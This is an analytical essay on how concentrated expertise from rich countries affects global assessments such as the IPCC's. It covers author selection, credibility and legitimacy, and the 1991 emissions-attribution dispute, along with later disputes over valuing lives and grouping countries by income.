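# Concentrated expertise in global assessments: lessons from climate science and global health for AI risk assessment

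## What a global assessment is and how expertise becomes concentrated

A global assessment is a report for governments in which appointed experts review the existing research on a worldwide problem. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body of 195 member governments that has issued assessments of climate science since 1990. Each IPCC cycle lasts roughly five to seven years and produces three long volumes, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it, followed by a shorter synthesis. The seventh cycle, AR7, is under way. Global health also has large assessments, and the International AI Safety Report has covered the risks of general-purpose artificial intelligence since January 2025.

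Global assessments cover worldwide problems, but a small number of rich countries supply a large share of the experts. This is true even in the IPCC, where that share has fallen over thirty years. What goes wrong when a few countries supply most of the experts on a worldwide risk, and what has helped?

Concentrated expertise can make countries distrust an assessment, and it can also weaken the content. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, remarked that many countries "simply do not trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". *Back to basics for the IPCC*, by Slade, Pathak and colleagues, who write as former members of the IPCC's support staff, quotes this remark as still true. On content, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a French climate scientist who co-chaired the physical-science group in the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle, argued that a more diverse group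 produces a sharper assessment because its members are readier to admit what they don't know of the research from other regions. She thinks this holds even for physics. *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, an analysis by Tandon (2023) for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports her remarks. The two harms should be considered separately because a remedy for distrust may not improve the content.

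### How the IPCC makes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own, as it stressed in a statement summarised by IISD, a Canadian policy institute. Its authors assess research published by others. The IPCC's procedures, which it has amended many times since 1999, set out the steps (IPCC, 2013).

Governments agree on the outline of an IPCC report before its authors are nominated. A scoping meeting of invited experts drafts the outline, and the plenary, the meeting of member governments, decides whether to go ahead and settles the scope, timetable and budget. For AR7, governments reached consensus on the outlines of the three volumes in February 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). The IPCC (2025) invited nominations for authors on 7 March. An author who thinks that a chapter is missing therefore joins too late to add it.

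Governments then nominate experts through national focal points, often their environment ministries or weather services. Observer organisations, such as international agencies and non-governmental bodies, can also nominate experts, as can members of the Bureau, the elected group of scientists who direct the work. Standring, in *Participant Diversity*, describes some focal points that forward every application and others that make their own selection first, sometimes considering whether the expert is likely to agree with government policy. Slade and colleagues report that many countries nominate nobody. One African author told Tandon that they never heard back from the national focal point and applied through an observer organisation instead.

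The Bureau makes the selection with help from technical support units, the small staff offices that serve each working group. For AR7, the IPCC chose 664 of 3,771 nominees, or about 18%. Selectors must aim for a range of scientific views, geographical spread, a balance of men and women, and a mix of new and experienced people. An author team should have "at least one and normally two or more" members from developing countries. Slade and colleagues say that current practice goes well beyond this minimum, with the aim of equal numbers from developed and developing countries.

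Selectors still put scientific expertise first, and they judge it partly by publications. Izidine Pinto, a lead author from Mozambique, told Tandon that African scientists are less likely to publish high-quality peer-reviewed work, which counts against them in selection. A lack of research funding at home therefore leads to fewer African authors, though nobody on the Bureau intends this.

The people selected each hold one of three posts. Coordinating lead authors run a chapter, lead authors write its sections, and review editors check that the writers have dealt properly with comments and that the text reflects genuine controversies. Published counts of "IPCC authors" normally cover these three posts. Lead authors may also enlist contributing authors, who supply text, graphs or data for them to work into the draft, as the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, explains.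 Each report has hundreds of these contributors, and Tandon left them out of her count as too numerous. The IPCC pays none of the authors.

The authors write a first draft from the literature. The rules favour peer-reviewed and internationally available work but allow other material if the authors can justify using it. Outside experts then normally have eight weeks to comment. The authors send a revised draft to governments and experts together for at least another eight weeks, and each government submits one integrated set of comments. Emilio Lèbre La Rovere, a Brazilian author of three assessments, told Tandon that a 200-page report could draw 1,000 pages of comments, which the authors have to address one by one.

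At the end the governments meet again to go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus. They "accept" the chapters as a whole, and each volume carries a notice that governments have not approved it in detail. A country with no author in a chapter can therefore still object to any sentence in the summary, but this is a poor substitute for having someone help write the chapter. The summary has to stay consistent with the chapters, so the country's delegates can't use the final meeting to bring in research that no author assessed.

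### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Whether a report made this way has any effect depends on how its users see it. The usual terms for this come from researchers at Harvard and their collaborators. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) drew them from studies of water management in the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop research and North Atlantic fisheries. An assessment is credible if its users think it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it bears on a choice they face and reaches them in time. It is legitimate if they regard the process behind it as unbiased, fair and attentive to their values and concerns.

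Salience, credibility and legitimacy are all judgements by a particular audience. American legislators and Zimbabwean farmers may judge the same forecast differently without either group being confused. Cash and colleagues also claim that each quality has a threshold, and that an assessment that falls below any one of them will probably fail, however well it does on the others. They quote Clark, Mitchell and others as saying that even a salient and credible assessment may not influence people in developing countries who believe it ignored their views. The claim about thresholds is plausible but hard to test, because they don't say where the thresholds lie and one can always find a missing quality in a report that nobody used.

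The Global Biodiversity Assessment shows how widely the three can differ in a single assessment. The UN Environment Programme presented it in November 1995, at a meeting of the countries that had joined the biodiversity convention. It was more than 1,000 pages long, and over 1,500 scientists and authors from more than 80 countries took part. Peer review was careful and the published reviews were generally good, but one participating scientist said that the assessment "sank like a lead balloon". The governments it was written for largely ignored it, and some developing countries were openly hostile.

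Cash and Clark (2001), in *From Science to Policy*, trace the failure largely to the independence that was meant to protect the science. The organisers worked apart from the convention and talked little with its members, some of whom had refused to condone any outside scientific assessment. Much of the text dealt with questions of no use to policymakers. Credibility was high, at least among scientists, but salience and legitimacy were low. Having authors from eighty countries did not fix that, because the governments cared about who had asked for the report and whether anybody had consulted them. Still, this is a single failure with several causes, and a convention so divided might well have ignored a better-designed assessment too.

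Widening participation can improve all three qualities or improve some at the expense of others. In an example from Cash and colleagues, scientists from developing countries join an assessment dominated by the North, bringing missing knowledge, raising more relevant questions and giving more people a stake in the result. But wider participation can also lead outsiders to conclude that politics has tainted the science, which reduces its credibility.

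People inside the IPCC disagree about which of these benefits is the real one. Standring separates a substantive case for diversity (different experience leads to better questions and answers) from an instrumental one (a diverse panel is easier to accept). He quotes an IPCC contributor who thought that "half a dozen white European men" could write a good report on any aspect of climate change, but that it would have a fraction of the impact. Masson-Delmotte clearly disagrees. In the contributor's view, concentrated authorship reduces only an assessment's impact. If Masson-Delmotte is right, it also reduces accuracy, which gives rich countries their own reason to fix it. Settling this requires comparing what the reports contain, because evidence of wider acceptance cannot show which view is right.

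### Four places where concentration can sit

"Concentrated expertise" usually brings to mind a list of authors. That is only one of four places to look.

Concentration is easiest to count among the people who write an assessment, but it also exists in the literature they assess. Authors can assess only what somebody has studied and written up, and there is less research on poorer countries. Language narrows the literature further. Yamina Saheb, a lead author in the IPCC's sixth cycle, told Tandon that authors may officially cite work in any UN language but that in practice everything is in English. Paywalls also restrict what authors can read. In the sixth cycle the IPCC offered authors from poorer countries access to journals through a UN library, but Slade and colleagues report that these authors could not run their own searches. They had to send requests to librarians and wait, and because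 the library lacked some of the papers, they relied on Northern co-authors to send copies.

People need access to data and models as well as papers, because reading about a model doesn't let them run it or change what goes into it. In the early 2000s, southern Africa got part of its El Niño forecasting from a US-funded institute at Columbia University in New York. Cash and colleagues describe the institute as struggling in the region as a foreign entity, and they cite work showing that farmers received forecasts late and did not know how to interpret them. Forecasting worked better in the Pacific islands, which also relied on American climate modellers. Unlike users in southern Africa, local agencies there could influence the models through a regional centre, which let them add their own rainfall and streamflow data and tell the modellers what they needed.

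The IPCC is funded by its two parent UN agencies and by voluntary payments from governments, and its trust fund helps experts from developing countries to take part. Governments also provide a good deal in kind. Each working group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and in practice the developed country's government hosts and funds the technical support unit, according to Slade and colleagues. These units also help to choose the authors. The IPCC's work therefore depends on a few governments, though this doesn't prove that donors influence the text. Funding also affects who has time to volunteer. La Rovere used to joke that climate change was his hobby, since he got no Brazilian funding for his IPCC work.

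Changing who writes an assessment may do little to change the papers, models and funding it relies on. As an invented example, suppose an international panel assesses a fungus that attacks cassava across the tropics. Of its 20 authors, 18 work in rich countries. They review 400 papers, 360 of them by teams at rich-country universities. Their forecasts come from two computer models, both run in Europe, and three European governments pay for the staff. After critics object, the organisers give half of the seats for the second edition to scientists who work in cassava-growing countries.

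| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in cassava-growing countries | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Papers by teams in those countries | 40 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Models run in those countries | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Share of the budget from those countries | none | none |

One of the new authors, an agronomist, knows that farmers spread the fungus by lending each other cuttings. Neither model includes this. She can add a sentence about the gap to the report, but she can't rerun the models with cuttings included, and she has no study to cite because nobody has funded one. The second edition has a more representative group of authors but the same forecasts as the first. Her sentence may still matter a lot if a funder reads it and pays for the study in time for the third edition.

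### Why counts of Southern authors differ

The share of IPCC authors from developing countries depends on how countries are grouped and how authors are assigned to them, and three quite different figures are defensible for the sixth cycle. The IPCC's own figure is 44%, which, as Carbon Brief's *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists* explains, covers citizens of developing countries and of "economies in transition" (roughly, the formerly planned economies of eastern Europe and the Soviet Union). Tandon gives 38% for the Global South, placing authors by the country of their institution. Standring gives 14% for countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income.

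Part of the difference comes from how countries are classified. Tandon sorts them by continent, with Asia, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean as South, and Europe, North America and Oceania as North. An author in Tokyo therefore counts as Southern and one in Fiji as Northern. Ukraine counts as North, though the IPCC classes it as an economy in transition. Standring's figure is so much lower because it counts only the poorest parts of the South.

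The rest comes from whether people are counted by citizenship or by workplace. Saheb was born in Algeria, holds French and Algerian citizenship, and lives and works in Paris. The French focal point warned her that competition among its applicants would be extremely tough, so on its advice she applied through Algeria, with French support, and was selected. The IPCC lists her as Algerian based on citizenship, though she would count as French based on where she works.

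Among the more than 350 entries in which country and citizenship differ, Tandon found that counting by citizenship instead of workplace raises the Southern share from 23% to 38%. She adds that fewer than 60 of roughly 4,000 entries pair a Northern country with a Southern one, too few to change her overall findings. That is fair for the whole period but somewhat understates how much these cases could matter in recent reports, because the 4,000 entries go back to 1990 and the IPCC began to record citizenship separately only in the fifth cycle. The gap between 44% and 38% does not isolate the effect of citizenship, because the two counts also use different maps.

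Workplace is the better guide to an author's library, salary and colleagues. Citizenship better indicates whether a government can point to one of its own nationals on the panel, which matters for legitimacy. Standring, drawing on an earlier study of the IPCC's mitigation authors, notes that many who count as Southern came up through academic and professional networks firmly rooted in the North. Both methods miss these ties. A scientist with a Brazilian passport and a post in Rio counts as Southern under either method, even if she trained in Paris and publishes mostly with people she met there.

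## The 1991 dispute over who causes greenhouse gas emissions

A dispute from 1991 comes closer than counts of authors to showing whether different authors would have written a different report. Research groups in Washington and Delhi worked from much the same emissions data but disagreed sharply about which countries were warming the planet. The dispute was over a reference book rather than an IPCC report, but governments had begun to negotiate a climate treaty that February, and a table of each country's share of emissions could affect who would have to pay.

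The Washington group was the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation. In *World Resources 1990–91* it estimated each country's net contribution to warming for 1987 and concluded that developing countries together caused nearly half of the total. Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* (1992) reported that this astonished people who blamed warming mainly on fossil fuel use in rich countries. Resources for the Future's *Carbon dioxide emissions and global warming* (1991) put developing countries' share at about 29% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and perhaps as much as 45% of all carbon emissions once deforestation was included. WRI's result therefore depended heavily on how it counted forests, rice fields and cattle.

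Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), a research and campaigning group in Delhi, replied in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). In the subtitle, they called WRI's work "a case of environmental colonialism". In April 1991, Garton reported in *Greenhouse* that they had accused WRI and two UN agencies of spreading disinformation. They objected to WRI's forest data, formula and moral assumptions, and a reader can accept any one of these objections without the others.

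### The forest data

WRI needed a yearly deforestation rate for each tropical country, because cleared forest releases carbon dioxide as it burns or rots. For Brazil it used the area cleared in 1987, about 8 million hectares, as the yearly rate for the whole decade. That year was exceptional, and Agarwal and Narain cited later estimates closer to 2 million. For India WRI assumed 1.5 million hectares a year, while a national survey found 47,500, less than a thirtieth as much. Agarwal and Narain thought the survey's figure might be too low, but even if the true rate was ten times higher, WRI's figure was still about three times too high.

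Agarwal had disputed this kind of claim before. According to Forsyth's profile, *Anil Agarwal*, he challenged the popular belief in 1987 that planting trees could end floods.

Critics who disagreed with CSE on other points also found the forest figures weak. The journal *Global Environmental Change* invited replies to the dispute, and *Down To Earth* printed excerpts. In one, Harold Brookfield of the Australian National University wrote that scientific data alone could not justify the weight people were giving to tropical deforestation. He still thought forest clearance had added significantly to emissions, and he faulted Agarwal and Narain for not stressing how uncertain the estimates were.

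The uncertainty matters because it is greatest for the sources that raise poor countries' share. Subak, in *Assessing emissions*, compared five ways of attributing emissions. Researchers could estimate a country's carbon dioxide from energy use to within about 6–10%. For carbon dioxide from changes in land use the range was about 50% even at the global level, and for methane from rice fields about 80%. The split between industrialised and developing countries changed greatly with what she counted:

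| What Subak counted | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from energy, 1860–1986 | 86% | 14% |
| The same, plus land clearance | 68–80% | 20–32% |
| Carbon dioxide from energy, current | 72% | 28% |
| The same, plus deforestation and some methane | 57% | 43% |
| All main gases and sources, current | 52–57% | 43–48% |

WRI's "nearly half" is close to the top of this range for developing countries. Even with better forest data, an analyst could have reached that figure by counting current emissions of every gas from every source, or 14% by counting only fossil carbon emitted since 1860. The deforestation rates needed correcting, but correcting them couldn't settle which emissions to count.

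### Who gets credit for the sinks

Oceans, forests and soils absorb much of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and natural processes also remove methane from the air. A country's net emissions depend on how much of this absorption is credited to it. WRI credited each country in proportion to its emissions, while Agarwal and Narain regarded these natural sinks as a common heritage and divided the credit by population.

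Suppose the world has only two countries. Country A emits 80 units and has 20% of the people, country B emits 20 units and has 80% of the people, and the sinks absorb 50 of the 100 units.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 80 | 20 |
| Sink credit under WRI's rule | 40 | 10 |
| Net emissions under WRI's rule | 40 | 10 |
| Sink credit under CSE's rule | 10 | 40 |
| Net emissions under CSE's rule | 70 | −20 |

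Both rules leave 50 units in the air, the physically correct total, so no measurement of the atmosphere could show which rule is right. WRI's rule gives each person in A sixteen times as much absorption as each person in B, only because each emits sixteen times as much. CSE correctly complained that the biggest polluter got the biggest share of the sinks.

But WRI's rule can also look harmless. A produces 80% of both gross and net emissions. For any single gas, the credit cancels out and WRI would have got the same shares by ignoring the sinks, so the people who built the index may not have thought they were giving anything away.

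Under CSE's rule, B has 20 units of unused allowance. Agarwal and Narain proposed that countries like B could trade their unused allowance with high emitters. If A bought all 20 units, it would still have 50 units of excess emissions, and B would be paid for absorption that A otherwise gets free.

CSE's rule greatly changed countries' shares of net emissions. Jodha (1992), in *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, reports that the United States' share rose from 17% to 27.4%, while China's fell from 6.4% to 0.57%. India no longer counted as a contributor, and Agarwal and Narain concluded that it could double its carbon dioxide emissions without threatening the climate. Down To Earth wrote in its summary that China too "no longer contributed", although China still had a small share.

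In Jodha's figures, the developed countries' share rose from 52.6% to 67% when CSE changed the sink rule, and then to 78.5% when it also corrected the deforestation rates. By this rough comparison, a little over half of the 26-point difference came from the sink rule, which was a choice about fairness, and the rest came from the deforestation data.

These differences could have changed how much countries paid to cut emissions. Resources for the Future listed some simple rules that negotiators might use to share the cost, including one that polluters pay in proportion to their emissions. If countries had contributed to a hypothetical $10 billion fund according to their shares of net emissions, China would have owed $640 million on WRI's figures and $57 million on CSE's.

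### Survival and luxury emissions

Agarwal and Narain's moral objection would stand even if WRI's data had been perfect. They distinguished the "survival emissions" of the poor from the "luxury emissions" of the rich. An index that converts every gas into a common unit treats methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field like carbon dioxide from a large car, even though the farmer can't stop emitting without giving up food.

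Zhao Songqiao, a geographer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, accepted the distinction and thought that nobody should restrict survival emissions, in which he included those from rice, livestock and meagre fuel use. But he found the term "environmental colonialism" too strong and believed that WRI had probably just overemphasised deforestation and the emissions of the poor. Subak gives a practical reason to treat farming differently. A landfill operator can capture methane and sell it as fuel, but cutting methane from rice or cattle would probably mean growing less rice or keeping fewer cattle, although better feed and breeding could achieve some reductions.

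The line between survival and luxury is hard to draw for whole countries. Agarwal and Narain argued that some of the largest emissions in developing countries came from activities that served Western consumers, such as logging for timber. Brookfield thought this was a strong point and agreed that importing countries might fairly take on part of those emissions. But CSE's formula ignores the distinction between survival and luxury. It gives each country an allowance based on its population, so the unused allowances of poor villagers can offset emissions from a rich Delhi household's air conditioning. Protecting survival emissions would require a calculation for people or activities within countries, which neither side had.

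### The defence of the index and the case against equal shares

Three WRI researchers, Hammond, Rodenburg and Moomaw, defended the index. Daniel Thery, a critic at a French research centre, lists clarity, simplicity and workability as the claims made for it. WRI's rule does have the advantage that it can be applied without first agreeing on each country's fair share of the oceans' capacity to absorb emissions. WRI also thought that the spread of emissions mattered in its own right. "Global warming is truly a global phenomenon, in both cause and potential effect," it wrote, in a passage that Michael Redclift quotes. Developing countries' emissions were growing faster than those of rich countries, so a treaty that ignored them would not have worked for long.

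Thery argued that the index was unworkable. WRI's method depended on how much of each gas accumulated in the atmosphere, and methane concentrations varied a lot from year to year for natural reasons. They fell in 1968 and from 1974 to 1978. Taken literally, the method would have credited every rice field and cattle herd in those years with reducing methane. Thery's paper, *Should we drop or replace the WRI global index?*, considers whether CSE's calculation should replace it. In the printed excerpt, he wanted WRI to drop the index and researchers to develop CSE's idea of permissible emissions. He also claimed that WRI's experts knew their method was weaker than the IPCC's and liked it because it spread responsibility around, but this is a critic's account of their motives.

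In 1992 Rajendra Pachauri, who later chaired the IPCC, published *A reappraisal of WRI's estimates of greenhouse gas emissions* with Gupta and Mehra. They agreed with CSE that WRI had ignored equity in dividing up the sinks and had used unreliable and outdated data. They added that WRI had not accounted for how long each gas stays in the air. They recalculated the shares with newer figures for India and Brazil and with the IPCC's global warming potentials, which convert each gas into an amount of carbon dioxide by comparing the heating effects of the two over a chosen period. They concluded that counting only current emissions was considerably biased against countries that had industrialised late.

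The period over which warming is counted can matter as much as the choice of sink rule. *Two-nation, one-pollutant model*, part of a book on who should pay for climate measures, compares the United States with India. In 1987 the United States emitted 7.9 times as much carbon dioxide as India. The ratio fell to three when methane was included and only the immediate warming effect was counted. Over 500 years it was between 5.7 and 6.7, because methane leaves the air much sooner than carbon dioxide. These ratios follow from physics, but choosing between them requires a judgment about how much the near future should count.

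CSE's equal shares are also a value choice. Brookfield called dividing sinks by population the "basic flaw" in CSE's argument, because the number of people in a country has no bearing on how much carbon the oceans absorb. He also noted that the method would conveniently increase developing countries' allowances, since most population growth was taking place there. He thought CSE came close to excusing developing countries until rich ones had been held to account, which he likened to letting burglars go free until the police had caught the corporate fraudsters.

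Population still compares well with the alternatives. Subak points out that sharing by land area would reward countries with large deserts or frozen regions, and that sharing by economic output would penalise poor countries that need more energy for each unit of output. Counting by nation is also odd, because a country could reduce its responsibility by splitting in two. Some researchers suggested counting only adults, which would reduce the reward for population growth. Brookfield's objection shows that sharing by population needs a moral argument, but so does WRI's rule, and CSE at least made its argument openly.

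The two groups disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. *Estimating national contributions of greenhouse gas emissions* (Ahuja, 1992) separates four questions: who caused the problem, how much each country may emit, who has the resources to act, and where action would do the most good. WRI's index roughly addressed the first, for a single year, while CSE's quotas addressed the second. WRI made the questions easy to confuse by presenting a single ranking in terms of responsibility, which readers could easily take as a guide to who should act.

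The dispute supports the view that outsiders can improve the content of an assessment as well as its acceptance. Agarwal and Narain found poor data, as well as a value choice in a formula that looked purely technical. They were not on WRI's team, but they needed its data and methods to do this. Jodha warned that scientists from the South could contribute little without the access that Northern analysts had. Nationality predicted people's positions only loosely. Thery, in France, wanted the index dropped, and Zhao, in China, thought CSE's language was unfair. The critics' advantage was that they knew Indian forests and had no stake in the formula.

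### What changed afterwards

WRI later gave readers more choice in how to compare countries' emissions. By 2008 its database gave both total and per-person emissions for 185 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). This change fits CSE's criticism, but it doesn't prove that CSE caused it. The IPCC had published its global warming potentials in 1990, which gave WRI a technical reason to revise its method regardless of CSE's criticism.

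Under the UN climate convention, governments report emissions and removals on their own territory, and no country gets credit for the open ocean. This differs from both sides' rules for the sinks and avoids the question of who owns the oceans. But somebody has to decide which carbon uptake in forests counts as the result of human action. Lamb, Andrew and colleagues (2026) found that different definitions of these removals are still one of three main reasons emissions estimates do not match.

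The convention opened for signature at Rio in June 1992, and 158 countries had signed by mid-October, according to Hayes and Smith's *Introduction*. It required developed countries to submit plans for stabilising their emissions. Its preamble notes that these countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and that emissions per person in developing countries were still low. This is close to what Agarwal and Narain wanted, though the convention sets no per-person quota for using the sinks.

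According to Narain's biography in RISD's *Global warming in an unequal world* (2022), a lecture announcement from an American design school, the book played "a critical role" in establishing the convention's principle of equity. The biography contains no evidence for this, and developing countries were already making similar demands. Redclift describes them arguing at IPCC meetings between 1988 and 1990 that rich countries should cut emissions, share technology and transfer money. The book may well have given their negotiators better arguments and numbers, but showing that would require drafts or testimony from the negotiations. Its influence on researchers is easier to document. A journal organised a debate around it, Ahuja wrote about the controversy, and Subak cites its per-person sink credits among the serious proposals for sharing out emissions.

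Better data haven't ended the argument, which returned in later disputes over equity in IPCC reports. In a paper for the Center for Global Development, Beynon, Wickstead and Veale compared many datasets of historical emissions and found that they gave fairly similar figures for developed countries' share. Developed countries account for about half of all greenhouse gas emissions since 1850 if the group includes every country in Annex I, the convention's list of developed countries and economies in transition. The share is below 40% if the group includes only the 23 countries with a formal duty to provide climate finance.

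## Whether Southern participation changed what climate assessments say

Scientists from poorer countries help write the chapters of an IPCC report, and their governments help negotiate its summary. Campaigners anywhere can supply arguments to both. Recruiting more Southern authors directly changes only who writes the chapters, so a change that a government forced on the summary is weak evidence that recruiting them would change what a report says.

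To show that Southern participation affected an assessment's content, one would want a draft from before the objection, a record of who objected, and a final text that changed the way the objectors wanted. One would also have to rule out that new research would have led to the same change. Few disputes leave such a record. A 1995 dispute over the value of a human life and a 2014 dispute over how to group countries come close, because outsiders saw both sets of drafts.

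### The value of a life in 1995

For the IPCC's second assessment, a team of economists that included David Pearce of University College London wrote a chapter on the "social costs" of climate change, meaning the damage expressed in money. Their draft estimated the damage in a single year, around 2050 or 2060, when greenhouse gas concentrations would have doubled and the world would have warmed by 2.5°C. It put the damage at 1.5–2% of gross world product, with losses of 1–1.5% of national product in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and 2–9% elsewhere.

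Some of this damage consisted of deaths, which the economists valued by willingness to pay. They took what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death and scaled it up to one "statistical life". The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that the resulting values ranged from $1.5 million in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones.

Suppose a safety measure spares each of 100,000 people a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, preventing one death on average. If each person would pay $15 for it in a rich country and $1 in a poor one, a statistical life is worth $1.5 million in the rich country and $100,000 in the poor one. People in the poor country may want to live just as much, but they have less money to spend on safety.

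The next table applies the chapter's values to an invented case in which warming kills 1,000 people in rich countries and 9,000 in poor ones.

| Value of a statistical life | Damage in rich countries | Damage in poor countries | Total | Poor countries' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $1.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.4 billion | 37.5% |
| $240,000 everywhere (the average) | $0.24 billion | $2.16 billion | $2.4 billion | 90% |
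| $1.5 million everywhere | $1.5 billion | $13.5 billion | $15 billion | 90% |

Valuing every life at the average leaves total damage unchanged but shifts most of it to poor countries, while using the rich-country figure makes the total more than six times larger. Critics who wanted equal values therefore also had to specify which value to use, and most wanted the higher one.

India objected first, in a letter that its environment minister, Kamal Nath, sent to the other heads of delegation on 24 March 1995, shortly before the climate convention's first conference in Berlin. The Global Commons Institute's *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995) reproduces the letter. Nath called the economists' cost-benefit procedures "absurd and discriminatory" and rejected any theory in which the value of a life depends on the victim's income. He also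 objected to their converting damage into US dollars at market exchange rates, which understates Indian losses because a rupee buys more in India than its exchange rate suggests. He complained, too, that the economists treated the industrialised countries' past emissions as "sunk costs" while blaming developing countries for possible future ones.

The Global Commons Institute was a small pressure group in London. According to Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?*, the institute's campaigner Aubrey Meyer had alerted developing countries to the chapter. The institute's case went further than Nath's. In *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, Meyer and Cooper (1995) argued that economists should ask how much compensation people would accept for a harm, since other people were imposing it on them. Income limits what people can pay to prevent a loss, but not the compensation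 they would demand for it. Meyer and Cooper valued every life at $1.5 million and applied rich-country prices to other losses as well. The work behind the chapter had valued a hectare of Chinese wetland at a tenth of a hectare in the OECD.

Meyer and Cooper also added damage that the draft had left out, such as deaths from malaria and malnutrition, and allowed for more warming. They concluded that damage in 2050 would probably be between 12% and 130% of gross world product. Because they changed so many assumptions at once, we can't tell from their range how much the value of life mattered. A yearly loss larger than gross world product is also hard to interpret, though it is possible if compensation isn't limited by income. They also said that the chapter adjusted damage for local purchasing power but divided it by national incomes without that adjustment. If so, the chapter overstated poor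 countries' percentage losses, which conflicts with the charge that it played those losses down.

Meyer's best technical point, which needed no moral premise, was that the valuations assumed people in poor countries would stay poor, while the IPCC's own emissions projections assumed those countries would grow richer. If their incomes rose, people there would be willing to pay more to avoid death, so the values for 2050 were too low even by the economists' own method.

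David Pearce refused to revise the chapter. "This is a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness," he told Fred Pearce. He said that a common value might be legitimate but was not what the IPCC had asked for, that averaging would barely change the overall result, and that there was no scientific basis for valuing all lives at the higher figure. As the table shows, he is right that averaging barely changes the total, but it greatly changes who suffers the damage. His last argument applies equally to the lower figure, because economists can measure what people would pay to avoid a risk, but whether that should decide how much a death counts is a moral question.

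The two sides also disagreed about what the chapter implied. Meyer pointed out that cutting emissions enough to prevent the doubling was estimated to cost more than 2% of gross world product, so governments would conclude that doing little was cheaper. Pearce replied that "there is plenty in our chapter to justify action" and that he had often called for it himself.

At a meeting in Geneva from 24 to 28 July 1995, governments refused to approve the summary. Down To Earth listed India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru among those that found errors in the work. Some Northerners objected too. Before the meeting, The Independent reported that Sir Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the British prime minister, had called the calculations "ludicrous" and had protested in writing to the IPCC's leaders. The summary had to match the chapter, but the governments had no power to rewrite the chapter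 and its authors wouldn't change it.

They got out of this by changing what surrounded the number. In the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, which the governments eventually approved, the draft's 1.5–2% became "a few per cent of world GDP", with considerably higher losses for developing countries as a share of theirs. That is loose enough to be consistent with the chapter. The summary also contains several statements that the critics wanted:

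- Economists have no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.
- The research comes mainly from developed countries, and economists have often extrapolated it to developing ones.
- Valuing all lives at the rich-country level would increase the estimated damage several times.

A government official who read only the summary would therefore learn that the total rests on a contested moral choice. But the IPCC put no alternative total beside it, and the chapter kept its method. Global Dashboard's account that the authors went back and redid the analysis does not fit with Pearce's refusal or the published chapter. The IPCC still used willingness to pay in its 2001 assessment, while conceding that monetary values remained controversial.

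Southern governments, not Southern authors, forced this change, with arguments that came partly from a London campaign group. Down To Earth named Rajendra Pachauri, of the Tata Energy Research Institute in Delhi, among the economists behind the work. He had criticized the World Resources Institute in 1992 for ignoring equity, yet the team's chapter still valued lives by income. He may have argued against this privately, but nearly all the studies available to the team used the same method.

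### Grouping countries by income in 2014

The draft summary of the fifth assessment's mitigation volume had text and figures that sorted countries into high-, upper-middle-, lower-middle- and low-income groups. Governments removed them at the 2014 approval meeting in Berlin, though the material stayed in the full report.

Energy Daily reported that one deleted figure showed upper-middle-income countries accounting for 75% of the rise in global emissions from 2000 to 2010. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute in Washington, cited unnamed sources who said that Saudi Arabia had objected to the income categories, with support from India, Qatar, Iraq, Egypt, Venezuela, Maldives, Syria and Sudan. These nine countries had a clear interest in avoiding such categories because none of them is in the climate convention's Annex I, whose members have heavier duties. Sorting by income would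 have put Saudi Arabia and Qatar in the same group as Germany and drawn attention to China.

The objection also had a technical side. In *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation*, published in *Science*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) argued that no grouping of countries is neutral. Incomes change quickly in some countries, a few large countries can dominate a group's total, and the result depends on the year used for sorting. The World Bank, for example, classed China as lower-middle income in 2000 and as upper-middle income by 2010. Sorting by 2010 incomes assigns the whole decade's growth in Chinese emissions to the upper-middle group, while sorting by 2000 incomes assigns it to the lower-middle group. Both charts would be accurate, but a reader who saw only the one based on 2010 incomes might conclude that upper-middle-income countries as a class should face limits.

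This is a good reason to show the data in two ways or to print a warning next to the figure. It is a weaker reason to delete the figure, since readers of the summary then learn nothing about where the growth came from. In *Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash and his co-authors nevertheless argued that governments should keep their power of approval. They thought insulating the scientists would make the summary less relevant to policy, because approval gives governments some ownership of the findings. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more, and earlier, so that such conflicts would come up before the last week.

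David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi published an opposing account in the same issue. Victor was more pessimistic about the process, telling National Geographic (2014) that consensus-based intergovernmental bodies are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics" and that he saw no way to fix this. He expected only small improvements and thought the public should look to individual governments and national assessments on the most controversial questions. He did not think the IPCC could avoid political difficulty by keeping to science because, Carbon Brief reported, he considered its conclusions inseparable from policy.

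Both sides therefore agreed that the groupings mixed facts and values, but they disagreed about whether governments could handle the mixture. Ottmar Edenhofer, the German economist who co-chaired the working group, defended the outcome as scientifically credible because authors had been present and had kept the summary consistent with the chapters. He also said, in the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, that the IPCC's real challenge was this mixing of facts and values, not its procedures. His defence covers only the text that remained, since a summary can be consistent with its chapters and still omit one of their main findings.

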